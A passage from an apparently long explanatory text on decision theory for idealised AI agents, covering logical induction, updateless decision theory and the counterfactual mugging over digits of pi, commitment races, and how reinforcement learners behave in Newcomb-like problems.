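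Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a rule raises the price of every share the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make money. The computer only needs to find prices close enough to these.

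The combined trader's gains over all days therefore total less than $1 (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …). If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings, while the budgets would limit its losses on all the others to $2. Its gains would then be unlimited too, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no single trader can exploit the market.

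Brouwer's theorem applies only if each trader's orders change continuously with the prices. One share might be for the statement "the price of this share today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would trade at every price. If the trader's orders have to change continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

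A toy market with two traders shows how prices can come to reflect a pattern. Each morning, the market offers shares in the statement that a slow program's output for that day will be even, and the program finishes that evening. One trader always buys and the other always sells. At a price of p dollars, the buyer wants 1 − p shares per dollar it holds, and the seller offers p shares per dollar it holds. Their orders match when p equals the buyer's fraction of all the money. Suppose both start with $1 and every output is even.

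| Day | Buyer's money | Seller's money | Morning price | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 50 cents | 0.50 |
| 2 | $1.25 | $0.75 | 63 cents | 0.47 |
| 3 | $1.43 | $0.57 | 71 cents | 0.41 |
| 4 | $1.54 | $0.46 | 77 cents | 0.35 |
| 5 | $1.62 | $0.38 | 81 cents | 0.31 |

On the fifth morning the market gives an even output a probability of 81%, although the calculation hasn't finished and neither trader understands the program. If the outputs began to alternate between even and odd, a third trader that bet on this pattern could take money from both and would soon have the most influence on the price. The full algorithm keeps adding traders, so it eventually includes one for every pattern that an efficient program could profit from.

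### Learning ahead of the proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and then proved that ten others follow. Many of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the algorithm lacked the property in question.

For example, suppose the price of some statement kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40. A trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one, and make at least 20 cents each time. So the price of every statement must converge, and the agent avoids the endless swings of a Bayesian that updates on proofs. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Theorems end up at $1 and refuted statements at $0, and if A and B can't both be true, the price of "A or B" is the sum of their prices.

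An agent that gave every statement a probability of zero until it saw a proof would eventually be right about every theorem. A logical inductor does better because it can anticipate proofs. If an efficient program can write down a series of theorems, the probability that the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the theorem prover doesn't reach the nth theorem until day 2ⁿ, an inductor that has learned the pattern by day 100 will be confident of the hundredth theorem about 10³⁰ days before the proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

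When there is no pattern to find, the agent learns the right frequency. Assuming that no efficient trader can predict very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as the digits get more remote. Each price stays near 10 cents until the agent can calculate the digit, so until then the agent can bet on it much as it would bet on the roll of a ten-sided die.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

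Prices are the output of a computation, so the market also has shares in statements about its own prices. Given a series of statements such as "today's price of this theorem is between 60 and 70 cents", a logical inductor learns to give the true ones a high probability and the false ones a low probability, except when the price is very close to 60 or 70 cents. The reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues described similar self-knowledge, but for probabilities that no computer could calculate. A computer can calculate a logical inductor's beliefs, although the inductor's self-knowledge is only approximate.

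Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can also handle sentences like Yudkowsky's "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Over a long series of such sentences, its probabilities approach 30%, and no efficient trader can make unlimited money by guessing which side of 30% each probability will fall on.

A logical inductor also learns to expect no change, on average, in its beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that an agent can meet this condition without trusting its later self. It might give a statement a 50% chance of being true, yet be sure that its later self will discover the answer and then believe the opposite. The average later belief it expects is still 50%.

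"Logical Induction" therefore proves something stronger. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, it now gives the statement at least 95% on that supposition. Statements such as "my later probability for this statement will be below 50%" have to be an exception, because an inductor that supposes its later probability will be above 95% can see at once that the statement is false. The theorem allows for this by giving the inductor only approximate information about its later probabilities.

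### How this fits with Gödel and Löb

By Gödel's and Löb's theorems, a consistent agent that reasons in PA can't prove in general that whatever PA proves is true. A logical inductor doesn't need such a proof, because its trust in PA is a high probability learned from experience.

Suppose the agent's theorem prover uses PA, and PA is consistent. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The probability that the agent assigns on day n to the statement "no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows. But PA can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, and the agent's probability that PA is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The agent can therefore be almost sure that no search it could ever carry out will find a contradiction, while remaining unsure whether one exists.

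Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the agent's beliefs as it does to proofs, because the derivation requires exact introspection and the agent's introspection is approximate. The theorem still affects the agent, however, because the agent must eventually become confident of everything PA proves. This is why a logical inductor eventually stops crossing the troll bridge. Its trust in its later self covers only beliefs, and the tiling theorems required extra assumptions to determine whether it should also leave its later self free to act.

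### An agent that has to decide today

These results offer little assurance to an agent that must decide now, because they concern the long run and no one can calculate how long that is. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any statement and any price below $1, a day after which the statement, if it were a theorem, would always cost more than that price. We could then search for a proof of the statement and, at the same time, for a day on which its price was too low for a theorem. One of the searches would succeed, because the price of a statement that is not a theorem never approaches $1. We could therefore find out whether any given statement was provable, which no computer can do in general.

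The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so no prices in the first million days could violate the criterion by themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an agent that is slow to learn how "and" works might, on day 17, give "A and B" a probability of 12% and B a probability of 1%. The usual formula would then give A a 1,200% probability given B, so their definition caps conditional probabilities at 100%. In the long run, conditioning works well, and a logical inductor that conditions on a new axiom is still a logical inductor. But two agents that satisfy the criterion could disagree about which policy is best and act on that disagreement long before their beliefs converge.

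The algorithm is also extremely inefficient. To set one day's prices, it tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every way of labelling the relevant statements true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which resembles practical methods that pool many predictors. A market with a few simple traders might likewise work well in a narrow field, though the researchers had not tried it.

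A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture can't tell it to concentrate on statements that bear on the conjecture. An agent looking for a better decision theory would need to direct its reasoning in this way and to come up with theories it had not yet considered. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein thought of the theory that explained it. An ideal Bayesian has every hypothesis in mind from the beginning, so it never discovers a new theory that explains old data. A logical inductor does get better at finding patterns in old data, but only by going through every efficient method one after another.

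Logical induction does not supply the missing theory of logical counterfactuals either. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give sensible answers about what would follow from a conjecture while the conjecture is still open, because it has to set prices that allow for either outcome. They have not proved this, and if the conjecture is refuted, its probability goes to zero.

An agent comparing its options asks the same kind of question about its own program. As it gets better at predicting its own choice, it has less reason to rely on its conditional probabilities for the other options.

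## Should an agent be updateless about mathematics too?

An updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging because it assigned a 50% prior probability to the coin landing heads. Omega can play the same game with a digit of π. It picks a digit that neither it nor the agent has calculated, say the trillionth. If the digit is even, Omega will ask the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega will give the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on an even digit. Omega then calculates the digit, shows the agent that it is even, and asks for the money.

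A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but an even digit of π could not have been odd, so Omega is asking for $100 for the sake of a logically impossible world. Yet before the calculation, the agent assigned "odd" a probability of one half, so the policy of paying was worth $4,950, the same as with the coin. An agent that is updateless about both mathematics and coins will pay, while one that is updateless only about coins will refuse.

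This assumes that Omega chose the digit fairly. If Omega already knew some digits, it could pick an even one and collect $100 at no risk. To reassure the agent, Omega could ask for a random number before explaining the game and use that number to select the digit.

### Paying for an impossible world

The argument for paying is that the agent would have committed to it before anyone did the calculation. Like Sandy in Demski's example, an agent that Omega can't rely on to pay is never offered the bet. The better such an agent gets at arithmetic, the worse it does in these problems, so it may come to prefer knowing less.

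Something similar can happen when a powerful agent deals with a weak one. The weak agent may cooperate only if it can confirm, by reasoning it can follow, that the powerful agent will cooperate too. A powerful agent that simulates its partner in full and then picks the best reply will fail this check. It could pass by sticking to the conclusion it would have reached by simple reasoning.

But hardly anyone would pay if Omega had used the third digit of π, which is a 4. The agent once didn't know that digit either, so the argument from commitment seems to imply that it should pay in this case too. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts about running UDT with limited computing power, suggests that the agent should defer to an earlier self, but let that self think about each question for a time proportional to the question's length. Saying "the trillionth digit of π" takes a moment,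 which isn't long enough to calculate the digit, so the agent pays. If Omega asks whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can see the answer as soon as it has read the number, so it refuses. The rule depends on wording. If Omega named the billionth digit by reciting "one plus one plus one" for several months, the agent could calculate the digit in the meantime and refuse to pay.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes paying harder to accept by repeating the game. Omega returns every week, forever, and always uses the same digit. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. By the hundredth week, the agent has handed over $10,000 to benefit a world that never existed. Under UDT, "always pay" is still better than "never pay", just as "pay" was better than "refuse" in the single game, so the agent pays for as long as Omega keeps asking. Demski suspects that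 many people who would happily pay once would eventually feel foolish.

He also sketches a way to justify paying only some of the time. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. He treats the odd and even worlds as two parties bargaining over the agent's policy, and chooses the policy that maximises the product of their final wealth, a standard rule in bargaining theory.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the digit is odd | Wealth if the digit is even | Product |
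|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice, whereas an agent that maximised expected wealth would pay all five times. Under this rule, an agent that started with $1 million would pay 4,950 times and then stop, if Omega kept coming. Demski admits that the analysis is rough. The agent in the even world only loses from the arrangement, so it would have no reason to agree except as part of a larger bargain.

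### Which earlier self should decide?

This problem is hard to avoid for an agent deriving its own decision theory, because the derivation consists largely of learning logical facts. Whenever the agent works out what a policy is worth, or finds a gap in an argument, its beliefs about logic change. If it concludes that it should be updateless about logic, it must pick a stage of its own reasoning to defer to. By a late stage it may already know the digit and see no reason to pay, but at an early stage it had barely begun to think and may have held foolish beliefs about the arguments that later led it to UDT.

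Demski raises the difficulty in a discussion of his post *Two Types of Updatelessness*, with a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. How many tests for primes should the agent apply before choosing its policy? Suppose Omega picks a random hundred-digit number. It asks for $100 if the number is not prime, and pays $10,000 if it is, on the usual condition. Paying is the better policy if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 101. The number turns out not to be prime, and the agent considers what it would have chosen at each stage of its reasoning:

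| What the agent had worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| How common primes of this size are | 1 in 230 | Refuse |
| Also that the number is odd | 1 in 115 | Refuse |
| Also that 3 does not divide it | 1 in 77 | Pay |
| Also that 5 and 7 do not divide it | 1 in 53 | Pay |
| That it is not prime | 0 | Refuse |

Nothing in UDT's formula picks out a row. Demski sees no clear line between being too updateless and not being updateless enough.

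One commenter proposed using Omega's ignorance instead of the agent's, so that the agent would ask how Omega chose the statement. Demski objected that some muggings are bad deals, and that an agent shouldn't give up $10 for $1 million in a wildly improbable world just because Omega considered that world likely. The commenter came to agree that one probably shouldn't pay Omega over the claim that the second prime number is 4. But how Omega chooses still matters. If Omega searches for complicated false statements, the agent should refuse even when it can't tell that they are false, but paying may be part of a good policy if Omega is equally likely to pick true ones.

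Another commenter tried to settle the matter with an agent that searches for proofs. The agent uses only short proofs, Omega can use medium-length ones, and proving whether the digit is even or odd takes a long one. If the digit is odd, Omega pays whenever it can prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays". The agent can prove that if it pays, it will lose $100 if the digit is even and gain $10,000 if it is odd. It finds no proof that refusing would do better, so it pays.

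However, the agent pays only because it can't work out what refusing would lead to. It can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. If there is one, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" would be vacuously true of every agent, and Omega would also reward those that refuse. An agent too weak to calculate the digit is also too weak to prove that the digit is hard to calculate. Someone replied that a logical inductor could become confident of this from experience, without a proof. The commenter accepted that this might work, in which case the agent could think briefly, choose the most promising successor program, and run it. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so after a brief run it might choose a terrible program.

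### Being wrong about mathematics once

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects to UDT mainly because early beliefs are unreliable. Its author spent a week asking updateless decision theorists how early a version of itself an agent should defer to, and found no agreement. The strictest answer is "as early as possible", even if the agent could then have known only what pure reason reveals. The author concedes that extending this to mathematics is elegant, but objects that an agent may then follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

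One could avoid this by having the agent make its commitments when it knows the basic facts about its world, without deferring to any earlier perspective. But an agent with limited computing power can't think through every useful commitment at that moment. It needs a way to honour commitments it thinks of only later, which UDT was supposed to provide.

The essay favors Son-of-EDT, which bases its commitments on the mathematics the original EDT agent had done before rewriting itself. This helps only if the original agent doesn't rewrite itself too soon. The essay also allows that UDT might work with a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become clever, though nobody has constructed such a prior.

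Demski, who is much more sympathetic to UDT, illustrates the danger with a place called Lizard World. An agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of being on Earth and a 50% chance of being among lizards who value updating for its own sake. The lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to update everywhere, including on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × $4,950 from Omega, so the agent refuses if the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. No amount of evidence that it is on Earth will change its decision. If the prior gave Lizard World only a 1% chance, a reward of $500,000 would have the same effect.

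An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, but a broad prior contains many such worlds. People who say that UDT pays in the counterfactual mugging are therefore assuming that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes. The problem is worse with mathematics, because an agent that hasn't thought for long may also give weight to imaginary lizards that could exist only if some false statement of arithmetic were true.

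### Revising the prior

Demski's "open-minded" alternative lets the agent change the prior it uses for UDT. In one version, which he calls Eventual Learning, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time must keep moving forward without limit. For example, the agent might act each day on the beliefs it had when it was half its present age. If it learned a digit of π on day 10, it would keep paying Omega for that digit until day 20, then stop. If Omega used a new digit each day, one the agent hadn't known at half its age, the agent would pay every time. It would also stop obeying the lizards once it had been sure for long enough that it was on Earth.

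Demski imagines an opponent who insists that this agent throws away good reasons. UDT departs from the best choice on a given branch only when, according to its prior, doing so brings a larger benefit elsewhere. An agent that planned to stop paying on day 20 would, at the start, want to commit itself to keep paying, so Eventual Learning is not reflectively stable. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior is not always a good reason. He adds that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself anyway, out of ignorance, and that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT. He and his colleagues have since sketched such theorems, but one of them holds even for absurd priors, so it gives an agent no reason to keep a bad prior.

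The opponent also argues that an agent can't help trusting its own prior, because the prior is its best description of the world. Demski answers that Alice can expect her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones, as long as she doesn't yet know what they will be. The opponent points out that Alice will use the later beliefs once she learns them, so she needs no special process of revision. But Alice would have to plan now for every set of beliefs she might come to hold, and her mind may be too small to contain them all.

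Demski's strongest argument is a thought experiment about AI design. Suppose we knew exactly what humans value and could build a UDT agent to pursue it, but knew only that the human prior was one of two candidates. An agent that stayed updateless between them might do something disastrous by the standards of the correct one. We would want it to find out which prior was correct and use that. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

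This is a good reason to let the prior change, but it doesn't explain what makes one prior more correct than another. Demski accepts that accuracy can't be the only standard. The most accurate belief about a coin that has landed tails is that it landed tails, and an agent with that prior would never pay Omega. He offers Eventual Learning to show that UDT can conflict with learning, even though an agent has to learn what problem it faces before UDT can solve it. He doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality.

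A commenter on Demski's essay suggested a simpler compromise, in which the agent relies on its prior about physics but updates on what it learns about logic. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of π. It never has to defer to an earlier self that was bad at mathematics, and never has a reason to avoid thinking. If it expects Omega to use a digit, it can still commit to paying before it does the calculation. The boundary between physics and logic may be hard to draw, though, because an agent can learn the same digit by observation, reading it off a calculator's screen, or by mathematics, working it out itself.

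### Learning and committing first

These proposals all face a trade-off. A fact about mathematics can help an agent in many situations that it can't foresee. But if the agent lets its choices depend on whether the digit is even, Omega can no longer count on it to pay. An updateless agent can learn the digit, use it to win a quiz, and still pay Omega. Before it learns the facts, though, it must decide which of its actions may depend on which facts. If it learned everything first and then decided what to ignore, that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

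Few agents will meet Omega, but bargaining can have the same structure. Suppose two agents must each push or yield. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one pushes, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both push, each gets 0. An agent that has hardly thought about its opponent gives it a 60% chance of yielding. Pushing is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and yielding is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If the agent thought longer, it might discover that its opponent is sure to push, and its best reply would then be to yield and get 1. An opponent that foresaw this would have good reason to push. So the agent commits to pushing before it thinks any further. If the opponent reasons in the same way, both push and get nothing.

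Decision theorists call this a commitment race. Each agent tries to decide before the other can influence it, and the surest way is to decide before thinking. The agents here make no error by the standards of their own priors. Two updateless agents with better priors might avoid the collision, but each would need such a prior before it began to reason about the other. An agent that always responded to what it learned would also avoid the collision, but it would get only 1 whenever its opponent committed first.

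Some uses of updatelessness involve no such gamble. *Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts the counterfactual mugging with a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. The predictor has less computing power than the agent and relies on general reasoning about how the agent chooses. The agent can simulate the predictor to learn its prediction. If the agent then treats the contents of the opaque box as settled, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent gets $1,000. If the agent instead chose as it would have before running the simulation, it would take one box, the predictor would foresee that, and the agent would get $1,000,000.

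Demski calls such cases "all-upside" because the agent that makes the choice is the one that becomes richer. The mugging is "mixed-upside" because the agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in. A commenter objected that different possible selves gain in both cases, since an agent that one-boxes never finds itself facing an empty box. Demski agreed, but said that the all-upside choice replaces one possible world with a definitely better one.

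This distinction matters for mathematics because an all-upside choice is good whatever probabilities the agent assigns, so the agent doesn't have to decide which stage of its reasoning to take them from. To evaluate the mugging over π, however, the agent needs a probability for a statement it now knows to be false. Demski would like a theory that handles all-upside cases perfectly, and would accept weaker guarantees in the others. He later wrote that he still found the distinction useful but that it had not led to any significant results.

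### The mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues use a variant of the original mugging to show how an updateless agent might escape a bad prior without giving up UDT. Omega's coin is biased, and every bias is equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some demonstration tosses. The toss that counts then lands tails, and Omega asks for $100. Whether the agent should take the demonstrations into account depends on how Omega decides whether to pay on heads.

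In one version, Omega considers what the agent would do on tails after seeing the same demonstrations. Let t be the probability of tails, given those demonstrations. For an agent that has seen them, the policy of paying is worth

(1 − t) × 10,000 − t × 100

This is positive when t is below 100/101, or about 99%. If all n demonstrations landed tails, the probability that the next toss will land tails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent should therefore pay after 98 tails in a row, is indifferent after 99, and should refuse after 100.

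In the other version, Omega ignores what the agent actually saw. It works out how likely the agent would have been to pay on tails, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen, and pays the $10,000 with that probability. Suppose some series of demonstrations would occur with probability w if the final toss landed tails. A policy of paying after that series raises Omega's chance of paying on heads by w, and costs $100 with probability w on tails. Averaged over all the biases, heads and tails are equally likely, so the policy gains

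0.5 × w × 10,000 − 0.5 × w × 100 = 4,950w

This is positive whatever the series was. Even after 100 tails in a row, the agent should pay as if the coin were fair.

UDT 1.1 gives both answers without changing its formula or its prior. The agent uses the evidence in exactly the cases where Omega does. When its choice on one branch doesn't affect the others, it behaves as if it had updated, as it does in problems without a predictor. Demski and colleagues hope that the same could hold for mathematics. An agent with poor early beliefs would then use what it had since worked out wherever that helped, and set that knowledge aside only when another agent's behaviour depended on its earlier ignorance.

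Lizard World shows a limit to this hope. The agent's prior determines whether its choice seems to affect other branches, and an agent with a bad prior may see such effects everywhere. The argument also has a technical problem, because it divides the possibilities by what the agent might observe, and nobody is sure what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. An agent that has thought for another hour may have changed its beliefs only by drawing more conclusions from what it already knew.

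Demski and colleagues therefore propose treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every set of beliefs the agent might have. But to weigh policies with UDT, the agent needs a sensible opinion about which beliefs it will have tomorrow. A logical inductor has none, because it assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements each day, and a statement that lists all of tomorrow's probabilities is far longer than any of those statements.

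### Attempts to build such an agent

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* includes a small version of the problem. An agent that reasons by logical induction can take $5 or $10. It knows the value of a bit, while a much more powerful predictor considers 0 and 1 equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward as long as the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. Once the agent knows that the bit is 0, it has nothing to gain from taking the $5. But if it takes the $10 in that case, it loses the reward when the bit is 1.

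In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski tries a direct solution. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its beliefs to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the conclusions of an inductor that runs for much longer. This handles several problems that seem to call for updatelessness, because the agent chooses its response to a discovery before making the discovery. But someone has to decide how long the short run should be, as with the primes, and Demski did not expect the method to yield the insight that a real solution would. The short-running inductor could keep learning slowly and occasionally revise the policy, but that would amount to a form of Eventual Learning, and the agent would eventually stop paying for an old digit.

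In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski added conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT that is updateless about logic. Demski and colleagues later called this version "not a very good one", and it led to no tiling theorem. The framework also left open which facts the agent should update on.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian Logical Induction" addresses the problem of size. The agent has probabilities for its own future lists of probabilities, and each day's change of belief counts as a Bayesian update on learning which list came true. Today's probability for any statement must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities for it, weighted by how likely each list is. This gives UDT something to use as an observation. But an agent could meet the condition by being certain that its beliefs will never change, and it would then have given zero probability to every change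 that did occur. Demski and colleagues conclude that the construction needs more conditions, and that UDT also requires sensible beliefs about what would happen if the agent took a given action in a given state of belief. They conjecture that it would help to require that the expected value of a sum equal the sum of the expected values, and that an agent that believes a general claim also believe its instances, however long they are to write down.

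The anonymous note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* applies Eisenstat's construction to an agent that learns over many rounds. But the agent re-evaluates its whole policy each round, using its current beliefs about mathematics. Once it worked out Omega's digit, it would count the policy of paying as a $100 loss. So the note shows how an agent that learns mathematics might keep its decision procedure, but not how it could remain updateless about what it learns.

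Diffractor's sequence uses learning theory, which studies the environments in which an agent can learn to do well. If environments can respond to an agent's policy in any way, no method will succeed in all of them, so Diffractor looks for a narrower class. The main tool is a measure of influence. An influence of 0.03 means that changing the action in one situation changes the probability of some event elsewhere by three percentage points. Roughly, the agent's early plans control its choice in a situation when the choice's influence on the beginning of the agent's history is greater than the situation's prior probability. If that prior probability is 1 in 1,000, an influence of 0.03 would be enough.

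Diffractor uses this measure to define exactly what it means for an agent to outgrow its early stupidity. The share of occasions on which the agent defers to any given early stage should shrink towards zero. Environments like Lizard World prevent this because every later choice in them influences the beginning. Limiting the total influence on each event excludes most such environments, but the limit only restricts what the agent believes possible, and the world could still contain them.

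For mathematics, the early self must also be able to answer questions it never considered at the time. Diffractor designs a logical inductor in which traders who bet on a statement may look only at the prices of statements in the same or earlier batches. The agent can then reconstruct what it would have believed about a new question without calculating infinitely many other prices. The drawbacks are that its early beliefs about extremely long statements remain unreliable and that insights about its later prospects can't correct its first estimates. The sequence's page lists five of ten planned posts, and the algorithm for the whole agent was due in the eighth.

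## Can an agent learn a decision theory from experience?

All the agents in those proposals begin with a decision theory and must work out how to combine it with what they learn. An agent could also begin without one. It would try things, record the results and do more of whatever had worked well. Its habits might come to fit a decision theory that nobody had given it.

In reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, a program chooses actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The method is defined without reference to causes, evidence or policies, so it may seem to offer a neutral test of which decision theory experience favours.

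### Doing what has worked

Suppose such a learner plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times against a predictor that foresees each choice with 99% accuracy. It averages about $990,000 when it one-boxes and $11,000 when it two-boxes, so it learns to one-box. These averages estimate what an EDT agent maximises. The learner doesn't estimate what the other choice would have earned on the same occasion, so the fact that the boxes' contents are already fixed doesn't affect what it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran ordinary learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and found that they settled on the choice with the higher expected utility.

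The result changes if the learner picks some of its actions at random and the predictor can't foresee the random draw. The opaque box is then full equally often whichever action the draw selects, so two-boxing averages $1,000 more. These random choices are the experiment the learner needs to estimate the quantities in CDT's formula.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies predictors of this second kind, which know the learner's probabilities but not the random choices it makes. The motivating example is a company's driverless cars, each of which chooses at random every day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which a car has chosen, so careful driving looks good in the records. If the company then makes all its cars drive carefully, people find out and start cutting them off.

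In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But two-boxing has the better record in every row, so the learner two-boxes more often and moves down the table until it earns only 5.

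### Where value-based learners can settle

Bell and colleagues consider "value-based" learners, which estimate the reward from each action in each situation and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. They call a policy ratifiable if, given that an agent follows it, every action the agent ever takes has the highest expected reward of those available. Their main theorem is that a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it eventually chooses the action with the highest estimate almost all the time. If it settled on any other policy, its estimates would eventually be higher for a better action, and it would switch to that action.

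In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring early may keep one-boxing by luck, because it no longer collects the evidence that two-boxing pays more. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable, so the theorem describes what these learners do but doesn't show that they are right to do it.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards change continuously with the learner's probabilities, but the learner may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicts the traveller will choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy because it gives the traveller an even chance of survival. But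 one common type of learner always puts nearly all its probability on the action with the higher estimated reward, so it can't settle on equal probabilities. Whenever it favours a city, Death is probably there, the estimate for that city falls, and the learner switches. It could choose each city half the time overall and still die nearly every time.

Learners whose probabilities change smoothly with their estimates do better. In a variant where being caught in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and these learners reliably found it as long as they reduced their randomness slowly. Yet Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners almost surely never converge. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, and a learner that comes close to this policy gets pushed away. In simulations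 of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, and the opponent used the learner's own probabilities, learners kept cycling between the moves. The researchers suspect the cycling would continue forever but couldn't prove it.

So whether reinforcement learning produces behaviour like EDT's or like CDT's depends partly on whether predictors can foresee the learner's random draws. It can also depend on who assigns the rewards. Oesterheld's *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019) analyses agents that try to get a high score from an overseer, and shows that their behaviour can depend on both their own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate scores. For example, an overseer who scores each choice by CDT before anyone opens the box will always give two-boxing the higher score. An agent that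 learns from those scores will two-box, however often this leaves it with little money.

### The counterfactual mugging as a training problem

The counterfactual mugging also fits the framework of Bell and colleagues, because Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do if it observed tails. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a practical way to build such environments. The environment stores a copy of the learner and runs it to compute what the learner would do in a situation that has not arisen.

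Suppose Omega tosses a new coin every round, and the learner pays $100 on tails with probability p. On heads, Omega gives it $10,000 with probability p. A learner that credits each action with the reward that follows it finds that paying always brings −$100 and refusing always brings nothing, so it learns to refuse. It receives $10,000 in some of the early heads rounds, but it makes no decision in those rounds, so it doesn't credit the money to paying. As p falls, Omega gives it the $10,000 less often, and its average winnings fall to zero.

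Crediting each action with rewards from later rounds as well does not help. Omega responds to p, and standard methods compare actions while holding p fixed, so the expected later rewards are the same whether the learner has just paid or refused. It would help if Omega based its decision on what the agent did the last time the coin landed tails. There is on average one heads round before the next tails, so paying $100 would earn an average of $10,000. But a CDT agent would pay in that case too, as an ordinary investment in its reputation.

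Another process might try out whole policies. It pays on every tails for ten rounds, refuses on every tails for ten rounds, and compares the totals. The paying policy earns more unless all ten of its tosses land tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. In the long run, paying averages $4,950 a round and refusing averages nothing, so this process learns to pay. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values directly to policies converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. They also mention a possible compromise, a learner that predicts expected reward as a function of its policy, though it is not yet clear how practical that is.

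Both learners face the same Omega but reach opposite conclusions because one assigns credit to actions and the other to policies. In each case, the designer made that choice before learning began.

The policy learner doesn't fully match UDT either. It has no prior over the coin and uses the average over many rounds instead, so it behaves updatelessly only with respect to things that vary from round to round. If Omega used the same even digit of π every time, the learner would discover that paying loses money and stop, whereas an agent that was updateless about mathematics would keep paying.

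| What gets the credit | What Omega uses | Average for paying | Average for refusing | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each action on tails | A new coin toss each round | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |
| The whole policy | A new coin toss each round | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |
| The whole policy | A new remote digit of π each round | $4,950 | $0 | Pays |
| The whole policy | The same even digit each round | −$100 | $0 | Refuses |

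### Hypotheses that bid for control

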